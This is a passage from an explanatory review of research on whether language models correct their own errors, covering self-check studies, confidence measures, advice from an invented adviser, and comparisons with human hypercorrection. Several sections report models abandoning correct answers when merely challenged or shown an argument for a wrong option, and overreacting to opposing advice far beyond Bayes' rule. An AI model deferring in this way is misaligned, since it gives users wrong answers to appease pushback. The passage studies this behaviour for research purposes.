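The strength of the verdict is the log-probability of Y minus that of N. The AUROCs come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different values for predicting the verdict on errors (0.481 for token-level confidence and 0.737 for stated confidence), but the pattern is the same.

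Token-level confidence did not predict which errors would persist. Stated confidence predicted this only modestly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.657. If the confidence scores for kept and changed errors followed bell curves of equal width, guessing "kept" for the more confident half of the errors and "changed" for the rest would be right about 61% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

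Most of this advantage seems to come through the verdict. Gemma stated lower confidence in the errors it later rejected, and it changed 98% of those. Among the errors it endorsed, token-level confidence, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict together predicted a change with an AUROC of only 0.556. So stated confidence mainly predicted whether Gemma would recognise an error, and barely predicted whether it would change an error it had endorsed.

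The design probably strengthens the link between verdict and revision, because the prompt for Gemma's second answer included its earlier verdict. A model is unlikely to repeat "Virgil van Dijk" when the prompt shows that it has just rejected that answer and asks for the correct one. The AUROC of 0.907 might well be lower if the last prompt left the verdict out.

Neither measure of confidence predicted whether a revision would succeed. A model with low confidence in van Dijk is more likely to drop him, but no more likely to replace him with Weghorst than with Depay. Over all 1,764 errors, stated confidence distinguished corrected errors from uncorrected ones with an AUROC of only 0.567. Activity inside the network predicted successful revisions somewhat better, at 0.614. Stated confidence therefore helps a little in predicting whether the same wrong answer will come back, but hardly at all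 in predicting whether the final answer will be right.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues designed the study to distinguish between two accounts of confidence from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order account, a single signal both selects the answer and determines the confidence in it. For example, a person judging whether a faint light appeared on the left or the right would choose the side with stronger evidence and be confident in proportion to the margin. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the chosen answer, which can use other information and so can conflict with the choice.

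They compare a language model generating an answer to recall, and the model processing the question together with the finished answer to recognition. Someone trying to recall a player's name may say the wrong one aloud and immediately recognise that it is wrong.

A model's simplest first-order signal is token-level confidence. If stated confidence only reflected that signal, it would not improve predictions of the verdict. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by using logistic regression to predict the verdict. Over all answers, token-level confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.832. Among the errors, token-level confidence contributed nothing detectable once the regression included stated confidence.

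This is good evidence that Gemma's self-evaluation is more than a report of how probable its words were. It is weaker evidence against first-order accounts in general. Kumaran and colleagues rule these accounts out by arguing that the chosen answer always has the strongest signal. But the strongest of many candidates may still have a probability of only 0.3, and a system could treat that as a sign that the answer is probably wrong without having a better one. Gemma's token-level confidence could have predicted its verdicts on errors in this way, but it did not.

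Token-level confidence is also a poor measure of the generation signal when several wordings of an answer compete. A stronger test would have measured how often sampled answers agree, counting different wordings of the same answer as one. Kumaran and colleagues drew 20 more answers to each question, but they used them to measure how often Gemma answered correctly, which requires the answer key, rather than how often its answers agreed.

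Stated confidence has an advantage of its own in this comparison because the rating and the verdict are replies to nearly the same question ("how likely is this answer to be right?" and "is this answer right?"), so some agreement between them is unsurprising. The second-order account better explains why Gemma rejected about 31% of its wrong answers but only 2% of its right ones.

### Planted answers, another task and a smaller model

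Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma endorsed another model's wrong answers as often as its own. They had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions: a plausible one, one that was on topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt attributed every answer, including Gemma's own, to a "candidate". Gemma endorsed 59% of its own errors, 31% of the plausible wrong answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones.

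Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards answers that the model generated itself. However, Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly the first time, so it could usually produce the right answer when it evaluated a planted wrong one. Its own errors came only from questions it had missed. This difference could account for much of the gap, and a fairer comparison would plant wrong answers only on the missed questions. The difference could also explain why stated confidence predicted the rejection of planted answers (AUROC 0.83 to 0.85 for whether the final answer differed from the planted one) much better than the rejection of Gemma's own errors, because a model that can produce the right answer gives a wrong one low confidence and then rejects it.

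They also tested Gemma on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Gemma almost never changed its answer on the first two kinds of item, so the analysis covers only 3,395 neutral items. They also ran the trivia experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, using 3,500 questions. The table gives the results. The shares of errors kept and uncorrected are calculated from the rates in the paper.

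| | Gemma, TriviaQA | Qwen, TriviaQA | Gemma, MNLI neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| Accuracy of second answers | 79.2% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| Errors endorsed | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| Errors kept unchanged | 51% | 49% | 52% |
| Changed errors that became right | about 33% | 27% | 90% |
| Errors left uncorrected | about 84% | 86% | 57% |
| AUROC of stated confidence for the verdict on errors | 0.703 | 0.655 | 0.567 |
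| AUROC of stated confidence for a successful revision | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.527 |

In all three cases, about half the errors survived unchanged, and stated confidence did not predict which revisions would succeed. A revision's chance of success depended heavily on the task. An MNLI item has only three labels, so a model that drops a wrong label and guesses between the other two would be right half the time. Gemma chose the right one 90% of the time. Trivia questions don't come with a short list of possible answers to guess from.

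Among the MNLI answers that Gemma endorsed, the wrong ones had a higher average stated confidence (0.61) than the right ones (0.57). Rechecking the least confident of these answers first would therefore have tended to prioritize right answers over wrong ones.

Qwen's results show why it matters to look at errors separately. Over all its answers, token-level confidence predicted the verdict better than stated confidence did (0.750 against 0.703). Among its errors, stated confidence was the better predictor (0.655 against 0.534). Token-level confidence is higher for right answers, and Qwen endorsed 95% of those, so token-level confidence predicts endorsement over the whole set even though it barely predicts which errors Qwen will endorse. Kumaran and colleagues do not report how well Qwen's stated confidence predicted whether it would change a wrong answer, so the AUROC of 0.657 rests on one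 model and one set of questions.

### Earlier self-checks

Self-checks had a poor reputation before this study, largely because of experiments that Huang and colleagues ran on four models in 2023. After one round of written review, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. GPT-4 lost 4 points on the first test and 2.5 on the second, while Llama-2-70B lost 18.5 and 26.5. When Huang's team used the answer key to keep the model from revising right answers, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

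Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also found that GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept their answers more often than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 did, and suggested that the GPT-4 models might be more confident or less easily swayed by the prompt. They did not measure confidence, so it is unclear from their data which explanation is right. The GPT-4 models' losses were also small. Each test used 200 questions, so a drop from 95.5% to 91.5% means eight fewer correct answers.

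Why would a self-check help Gemma and hurt GPT-4? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the correction rate and $h$ the cave rate. The self-check breaks even when $r = h\,a/(1-a)$. For Gemma's 75.5% on TriviaQA, the correction rate has to be about 3 times the cave rate. For GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, it has to be about 21 times as high, and a cave rate of 5% would cost more than correcting every single error would gain. A fall in accuracy is therefore compatible with a model that corrects a good share of its errors, and a paper that reports only accuracy before and after does not show how many errors persisted.

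Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, looked at individual answers. They treated a model's willingness to keep its answer as a kind of confidence, and compared it with stated and token-level confidence. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral Large 2 a set of 187 questions about causes and 250 about whether an argument is valid, then prompted the models with "Please think again carefully." The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

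| Model | Causes: right answers | Causes: wrong answers | Arguments: right answers | Arguments: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 51% | 86% | 83% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 80% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Every question had two options, so changing a wrong answer always corrected it. GPT-4-Turbo corrected 98% of its errors on questions about arguments but also abandoned 83% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%. Pawitan and Holmes warn that a user who knows the right answer, and asks the model to reconsider only when it is wrong, will overestimate its ability to correct itself.

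Stated confidence was somewhat related to whether a model kept its answer. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o kept 93% of the answers it had rated at least 95 out of 100 for confidence, and 77% of the others. The differences for GPT-4-Turbo (42% against 27%) and Mistral (16% against 0%) were in the same direction but could be due to chance. On the questions about arguments, both GPT models stated a confidence of 100 for every answer, so the ratings could not predict which answers they would keep.

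Pawitan and Holmes found a strong positive association between token-level confidence and keeping an answer, but they calculated it over right and wrong answers together. As with Qwen, token-level confidence can predict which answers a model keeps simply because right answers have higher probabilities and survive more often. The apparent conflict with the result for Gemma may come from this pooling or from the difference in tasks, since the probability of a single word such as "valid" is not split among paraphrases. The data do not show whether token-level confidence predicts persistence among errors on yes-or-no questions.

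### How the instruction affects persistence

The instruction "Please think again carefully" gives no reason to doubt the answer, but a model may well treat it as a hint that the answer was wrong. Pawitan and Holmes tried two alternatives on the questions about causes. In one, they told the model that they always ask for a double check. In the other, they gave the original instruction only after the model had stated its confidence. With this second change, the share of answers the model kept rose from 13% to 98% for Mistral, from 39% to 65% for GPT-4-Turbo, and from 83% to 98% for GPT-4o.

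A model that has just rated its confidence at 95% may repeat its answer to stay consistent with that rating. If a study asks for confidence and reflection in the same conversation, the rating itself could therefore make the model more likely to keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the rating out of the later prompts. When GPT-4o and Mistral gave their ratings in the same conversation, they kept almost every answer regardless of the rating, so confidence no longer predicted which answers they kept.

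Zhang tested five instructions on 11 open models, using yes-or-no questions about short passages and holding the first answers fixed. The instructions ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral request to check for consistency. Stronger encouragement to switch produced more new errors than corrections.

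The software that processes a model's replies can also make its answers appear to persist. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, got 533 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right both before and after its self-check, with no corrections and no new errors. Its instructions were to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction, and to reply with KEEP or CHANGE. It replied KEEP 869 times, and the software filled in KEEP by default another 432 times. A model that always chose to keep its answer would have produced the same totals, so readers can't attribute persistence to the model unless the study reports such rules.

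### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to correct

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes the error depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer errors but the remaining ones may be harder to correct. Under this hypothesis, weaker models make many shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, which a second look can fix, while stronger models' errors come from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly about it. Li tested three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked them to check and correct the solutions they had got wrong.

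| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | 95% interval for the correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 5 (17%) | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 43 (29%) | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 45 (27%) | 20–34% |

Li calls the low correction rate of the most accurate model the accuracy-correction paradox. The evidence for this paradox is weak. DeepSeek's rate is based on only 5 corrections, 3 more would have raised it to GPT-3.5's rate, and the intervals overlap widely. Of the two weaker models, the more accurate one corrected slightly more of its errors, which is the reverse of the paradox.

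The evidence on the depth of the errors is even weaker. Li had each model classify its own mistakes, although Claude 3 Haiku identified only a tenth of its mistakes. GPT-3.5 labelled 62% of its errors as slips in calculation, against 22% for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's shares for the three types of error, 44%, 33% and 22%, would fit a sample of nine errors and cannot come from 30.

Li's comparison of recognising and correcting errors is more informative. Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it recognised, whereas Gemma's verdict largely determined whether its answer changed. Gemma's verdict was in its context when it answered again, while Li asked for the verdict and the correction in separate prompts. A model that works through a problem afresh can reach the right answer without judging the old one wrong. Li also asked for a confidence rating of high, medium or low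 with each verdict, but does not relate these ratings to the corrections.

In Zhang's counts for other models on GSM8K, the share of errors corrected does not fall steadily as accuracy rises. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy and corrected 35% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, started at 80% and corrected 48%, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92% and corrected 27%. The models did not all receive the same instructions, and 17% is suspiciously low, since Huang and colleagues measured 62% on these problems with the older Llama-2-70B. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's corrections may have made up for a first prompt that suited it badly.

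### Self-checks on newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of Li's hypothesis, with more recent models and several kinds of task. In the SAT task, the model must find true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) contains reasoning puzzles, some open-ended and some multiple-choice. The last task is a set of 200 multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE). The correction rates below are calculated from the shares of answers that stayed wrong or became right.

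| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple-choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 9% | 25% | 16% |

Gemini Pro (version 2.5 for HLE and a preview of version 3 for the rest) was the most accurate model on all four tasks. It had the lowest correction rate on the open-ended puzzles, as Li's hypothesis predicts. It came second on the multiple-choice puzzles and third on HLE. It corrected all of its errors on SAT, but it made only about seven. Stronger models' errors therefore do not always resist correction.

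The task made a bigger difference than the model. A proposed solution to a SAT problem is easy to check because the model only has to check each clause, and every model corrected about half or more of its errors on these problems. On HLE, every model corrected less than a fifth. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each of the 23 types of BBEH puzzle. Self-checking tended to raise accuracy more on the types rated easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Accuracy rose by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4 on film recommendations.

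The self-check often overturned right answers on HLE as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 22 of the 200 questions right and kept only 5 of those answers. It also corrected 22 wrong answers, so its accuracy rose slightly, from 11% to 13.5%. So few of its answers to these multiple-choice questions were right at first that many of the right ones were probably lucky guesses, which the model had no more reason to keep than its errors.

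Stav and colleagues did not ask for confidence, and they grouped changes from one wrong answer to another with repeated errors. Their results show how many errors went uncorrected, but not how many persisted or whether confident errors were more likely to persist.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) recorded the stated confidence of six newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as they matched three handwritten exam answers to their writers' age and sex. For five of the six, confidence was unrelated to whether the match was right, or was higher when it was wrong. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from random matching, with an average confidence of 88%. Three texts, chosen because they defy stereotypes about age, are a narrow basis for judging these models. Lee also revealed the right answers before asking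 the models to explain their choices, so the experiment does not show whether they would have found their errors or stood by them on their own.

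## Experiments with challenges, advice and corrections

In a self-check, a model has only its own earlier answer to go on, but a user who objects, suggests another answer or supplies the right one gives it something to weigh that answer against. Ideally, a model would give up its least confident answers first. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested whether models do this, using advice from an invented adviser, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Kumaran also led the self-check study of Gemma 3 27B, but the advice experiment used a different task and mostly a smaller model.

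### City latitudes and an invented adviser

The main experiment asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Kumaran and colleagues made the wrong option by raising or lowering the right one by 50%, so 16.8 must be right here. They chose 50% so that Gemma would answer about 75% of the questions correctly.

Gemma first chose option a or b. Its confidence was token-level, calculated from the scores $z$ for the two letters with temperature scaling. With two options, the formula reduces to

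$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{other}})/3.3}}.$$

The temperature of 3.3 came from a separate set of 40,000 questions. With it, a score difference of 4 gives a confidence of 0.77, instead of 0.98 without scaling. Scaled confidence had an ECE of 0.09 on these questions and an AUROC of 0.88 for telling right answers from wrong ones, so it was a good guide to accuracy on this task.

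A second prompt repeated the question and described another language model, trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, chose the other option, or gave neutral advice, with "xx" in place of an answer. The prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The two ways of treating the first answer, three kinds of advice and six stated accuracies made 36 versions of the prompt, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The adviser was fictional, so its stated accuracy was unrelated to how often its advice was right.

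Researchers can hide a first answer from a model but not from people, who remember what they said. Hiding it also changes what the experiment measures, because Gemma is then answering the question again with a hint rather than reflecting on an answer it has given. The version with the answer visible is closer to a chat.

### The effect of seeing the first answer

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The table breaks these averages down by type of advice. The figure for neutral advice with the answer hidden can be calculated from the other values.

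| First answer | Neutral advice | Agreeing advice | Opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | about 12% changed | almost none | 85.0% |
| Visible | none | none | 39.2% |

Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was visible and the advice was neutral. About a quarter of its first answers were wrong, and all of these hundreds of errors survived, so confidence could not predict which ones would persist. The neutral prompt only told Gemma that it could change its answer if it wanted to. Pawitan and Holmes had used a different instruction, "Please think again carefully", which led other models to change many of their answers.

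Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency a choice-supportive bias, after people's habit of becoming more confident in an option once they have chosen it. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

They then tested three explanations. One was that Gemma had simply copied the visible answer without processing the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own right ones, so it was not just copying. The test is weak evidence about real errors, however, because Gemma could easily identify the planted answers as wrong.

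Another possible explanation for the bias was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network. Kumaran and colleagues listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained all the relevant information. The bias remained, with 33.2% of answers changed when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own. But this prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to discount the answer. A fairer test would have included the same warning with Gemma's own answers.

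### Opposing advice and Bayes' rule

How far should an adviser's disagreement lower a model's confidence? Suppose Gemma has given 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 900 are right, and an adviser with 70% accuracy considers the same questions. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's, it will disagree with 30% of the right answers, or 270, and with 70% of the wrong ones, or 70. Among these 340 disagreements, Gemma is right 270 times, or 79% of the time. Its confidence should therefore fall from 0.90 to 0.79, and it should keep its answer. In general, for confidence $c$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$, Bayes' rule gives

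$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}.$$

The result is below one half only when $c$ is less than $a$, so a model that follows the rule switches only if the adviser is more likely than the model to be right. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect.

Gemma changed its answer far more readily than this. Kumaran and colleagues hid its first answer and measured how often it followed opposing advice at each level of confidence, using 10,000 questions per condition. They left out advisers above 70% accuracy because Gemma followed those almost every time.

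| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Bayes' rule switches below a confidence of | Gemma switched half the time at a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The share of changed answers did not fall evenly as confidence rose. An S-shaped curve,

$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{A}{1 + e^{-b(c - c_0)}},$$

fitted it much better than a straight line did, with $R^2$ of 0.96 against 0.69. Here $A$ is the highest share of changes, $c_0$ the midpoint and $b$ the steepness, which ranged from −11.8 to −18.5. With $A = 1$, $b = -15$ and a midpoint of 0.77, the curve gives 82% changed at a confidence of 0.67 and 18% at 0.87. Without advice, the decline was gradual and close to a straight line.

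Gemma's confidence also moved too far. On average, opposing advice changed it by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule calls for, and agreeing advice by 1.10 times as much. In the example above, a drop 2.58 times the size Bayes' rule calls for would take confidence from 0.90 to about 0.63. The real drop was probably larger for such answers, since Gemma switched more than half the time at 0.9 when the adviser had 70% accuracy. The average needs some caution because individual ratios can be very large when the rule calls for a tiny change, and the ratio is undefined at 50% accuracy, where the rule calls for no change.

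The rule assumes that the two models make independent mistakes, but dropping that assumption would not justify Gemma's larger change. According to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same data, so the models might share some errors. For advisers less accurate than Gemma, shared errors would make disagreement weaker evidence against Gemma's answer, and the right change would be even smaller.

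### Two biases that can cancel out

When Gemma saw both its first answer and an objection, the two biases had opposite effects. The next table also includes results for the larger Gemma and two OpenAI models. The last three columns show how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was above (+) or below (−) the value from Bayes' rule. OpenAI did not provide token scores for o1-preview, so its confidence is missing.

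| Model | Changed, opposing advice, hidden | Changed, opposing advice, visible | Gap, neutral, visible | Gap, opposing, hidden | Gap, opposing, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – | – |

When shown both its answer and the objection, Gemma 3 27B was within 0.01 of the Bayesian value, on average, because it gave too much weight to each and the two errors largely cancelled out. GPT-4o had a similar bias towards its own answer when nobody objected, but it followed opposing advice almost as often with its answer visible as without. Two models that state similar confidence can therefore react very differently, and so can one model asked in two ways.

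Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity to opposing advice may come from training on human preferences, which can reward deference, but they did not compare models with and without it. They also note that simple deference would make a model overreact to agreement as well, but Gemma hardly did.

### Right and wrong answers in the same curve

None of the main analyses separates Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence was strongly related to changes of mind overall ($R^2$ of 0.96 in a regression that also included the type of advice and the display), but this could be partly because right answers are more stable, as in the pooled self-check results.

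In a calibrated model, the share of right answers rises in step with confidence. If right and wrong answers each changed at a fixed rate, the overall share of changed answers would therefore follow a straight line when plotted against confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found roughly this pattern when the advice was neutral and the answer was hidden, so their result is compatible with confidence having no influence on which errors survive.

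This mixture alone cannot produce the steep curve under opposing advice. If Gemma dropped right answers at one fixed rate and wrong answers at another, the overall rate could change by at most 20 percentage points between confidences of 0.67 and 0.87, but the example curve falls by 64. So confidence must have affected how often Gemma dropped right answers, wrong answers or both. The effect could still be limited to right answers. The curve would look the same if Gemma had dropped all its wrong answers regardless of confidence, along with 73% of its right answers at 0.67 and 6% at 0.87.

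In the same paper, Kumaran and colleagues turned 2,000 questions from SimpleQA, the factual test by Wei and colleagues, into multiple-choice questions with four options. Gemma got only 40.5% right. Their regression again linked higher confidence with fewer changes of mind. If its coefficients apply to confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, as the equations indicate, an increase in confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds of keeping an answer by about 1.6. Showing Gemma its answer multiplies them by about 4. The estimate for confidence is based on final confidence as well as changes of answer, and it still pools right and wrong answers. But since about 60% of the answers were wrong, it is better evidence than the latitude results that confidence matters somewhat for errors.

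### Arguments for a wrong answer

The invented adviser gave an answer and an accuracy but no reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave models reasons but no adviser. They had seven models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong options on MMLU. In a new session, a model answered the question normally. If the answer was correct, they showed the model an argument for a wrong option, without claiming that anyone disagreed, and asked again.

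Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Longer arguments did not consistently change the rate. It depended much more on which model received an argument than on which model wrote it.

Answers that later flipped contained more hedging and were longer than those the models kept. Hedging is a form of verbal confidence, but unlike stated confidence, it appears without anyone asking the model to rate its answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues treat the connection as descriptive rather than predictive. The comparison appears to pool the seven models, so the connection could arise because the models that hedge most also flip most, even if hedging predicts nothing within a single model. Comparing flipped and kept answers within each model would settle this.

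Models also flipped more often when the prompt said that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. The average flip rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7%, and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 64.3% to 83.0%. This fits the choice-supportive bias, although here the effect drew models away from their first answer instead of keeping them on it. In both experiments, models gave extra weight to text labelled as their own.

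The study challenged only correct answers, so it shows that hedged correct answers are less stable than confident ones, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of errors. An argument for the right answer might correct confident errors as often as hesitant ones.

### Doubt and contradiction without reasons

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged wrong answers as well as right ones. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then continued each first answer in three separate conversations. They replied "Are you sure?" in one and "You are wrong!" in another, and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 100 in the third. Because of this separation, giving a rating could not make a model more consistent when challenged. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

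| Model | Wrong first answers | Still wrong after "Are you sure?" | Still wrong after "You are wrong!" | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 59 (86%) | 58 (84%) | 9 of 131 | 93 of 131 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 24 (77%) | 20 (65%) | 2 of 169 | 14 of 169 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67 | 61 (91%) | 56 (84%) | 72 of 133 | 30 of 133 |
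| Llama 4 Scout | 127 | 115 (91%) | 109 (86%) | 6 of 73 | 14 of 73 |

When the model's answer was wrong, "You are wrong!" led to only slightly more corrections than "Are you sure?", even though it was true. The counts combine repeated errors with new ones, so they do not show how many errors persisted.

The wording of the challenge had a much larger effect on right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 of them when asked if it was sure and 93 when told that it was wrong, while GPT-5.2 abandoned more when asked than when told. Both challenges followed the same first answers, given with the same confidence, so that confidence cannot explain the difference between the two wordings.

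Saadat and Nemzer also score each model's stated confidence. A right answer with a rating of $x$ adds $x$ points, and a wrong one subtracts $x$. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, which they interpret to mean that it was generally more confident when right. But a model with 169 right and 31 wrong answers would score 13,800 by rating every answer at 100, so Gemini could have reached its total by being almost always certain, whether it was right or wrong.

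The other models' scores support conclusions that the paper doesn't draw. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, but would have scored only 6,600 if it had rated every answer at 100. Even if it rated all its right answers at 100, its average rating for wrong answers must have been 71 or lower. By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average for wrong answers was at most 76. On average, GPT-5.2 therefore rated its right answers at least 29 points higher than its wrong ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least 24 points higher. Llama 4 Scout would have got its score of −1,785 by rating every answer at about 33, so the score doesn't show whether it could tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

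These two models' ratings clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, yet the same models abandoned the most right answers. The ratings could have helped determine which answers to keep, but evidently they did not prevent the changes. Saadat and Nemzer compare confidence and stability only model by model, so their paper does not show whether errors with higher ratings were more likely to remain. They have published the evaluation data, and anyone with the ratings and second answers for each question could calculate this.

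### Why confident errors are easier to correct in people

People show the opposite pattern when someone gives them the right answer. They are more likely to remember a correction if they were confident in their mistake, which is called the hypercorrection effect. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, ran five experiments on this effect, based on an earlier design by Butterfield and Metcalfe. Columbia University students answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence from "sure wrong" to "sure correct", and saw an answer, sometimes a false one, for two seconds. They then tried to recall the answers they had been shown. In a final test, they gave the answers they believed to be true.

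Metcalfe and Eich measured the effect with a gamma correlation. Gamma is calculated for one person from all pairs of errors of which the person later corrected only one, excluding pairs with equal confidence. It is the share of these pairs in which the corrected error had the higher confidence, minus the share in which it had the lower. A gamma of 0.26 means that the corrected error had the higher confidence in 63% of these pairs and the lower in 37%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.63 if no pairs had equal confidence.

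The table shows what happened after students made an error and saw the true answer.

| Experiment | Students told which feedback was true | Recalled the true answer at once | Gamma | Gave the true answer in the final test | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 58% | 0.29 | 48% | 0.08 |
| 2 | Yes | 67% | 0.27 | 66% | 0.25 |
| 3 | No | 65% | 0.26 | 56% | 0.10 |
| 4 | No | 53% | 0.32 | 42% | 0.10 |
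| 5 | Yes | 56% | 0.39 | 63% | 0.35 |

The immediate effect is about as large as the one for Gemma 3 27B in the self-check experiment, but in the opposite direction. Gemma's stated confidence predicted which errors it would repeat with an AUROC of 0.657. When an error the students corrected was paired with one they failed to correct, they had been more confident in the corrected error in 63% to 70% of pairs.

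A student who is shown the correct answer, however, only has to remember it. Gemma had to notice its mistake and find a replacement from its own knowledge, and most of its replacements were wrong too. The hypercorrection effect is therefore not evidence that people readily abandon confident errors when they reconsider them without being told the answer.

Metcalfe and Eich discuss two reasons why confidence in an error might help people correct it. An unexpected correction seems to attract attention. In earlier recordings, brain activity showed an exaggerated response about 400 milliseconds after feedback on a confident error. People also tend to know more about subjects on which they make confident errors. Someone who names Minnesota as the largest US state east of the Mississippi can see at once why Georgia is a better answer if they know roughly where the river runs.

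This second explanation also applies to unaided reflection. Metcalfe and Eich cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to produce the right answer on a second guess, before seeing any feedback, if they had been confident in their first, wrong answer. Gemma's stated confidence, by contrast, did not predict whether it would replace a wrong answer with the right one.

In the three experiments that gave false feedback after errors, students remembered false answers, like true ones, better when they had been confident in their errors. The effect therefore doesn't mean that confident people are better at recognising the truth. After a right answer, higher confidence did not help students remember false feedback, and in most of the experiments it made them more likely to return to the right answer in the final test.

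The nearest equivalent in the latitude experiment is opposing advice from a highly accurate adviser. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma followed such advice almost every time, so there was little variation for its confidence to predict. But Gemma had the replacement answer in its prompt when it responded, whereas the students had to recall theirs later.

An accepted correction may not last. Several earlier studies cited by Metcalfe and Eich found that the hypercorrection effect lasts a week or more when all the feedback is true. In their own experiments, which mixed true and false answers, the effect was weak or undetectable by the final test unless students knew which feedback to trust. A language model that accepts a correction normally keeps it only as text in that conversation. Its network does not change, so the confident error is likely to return when a user asks the same question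 in a new chat.

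## Whether false answers are held more firmly than true ones

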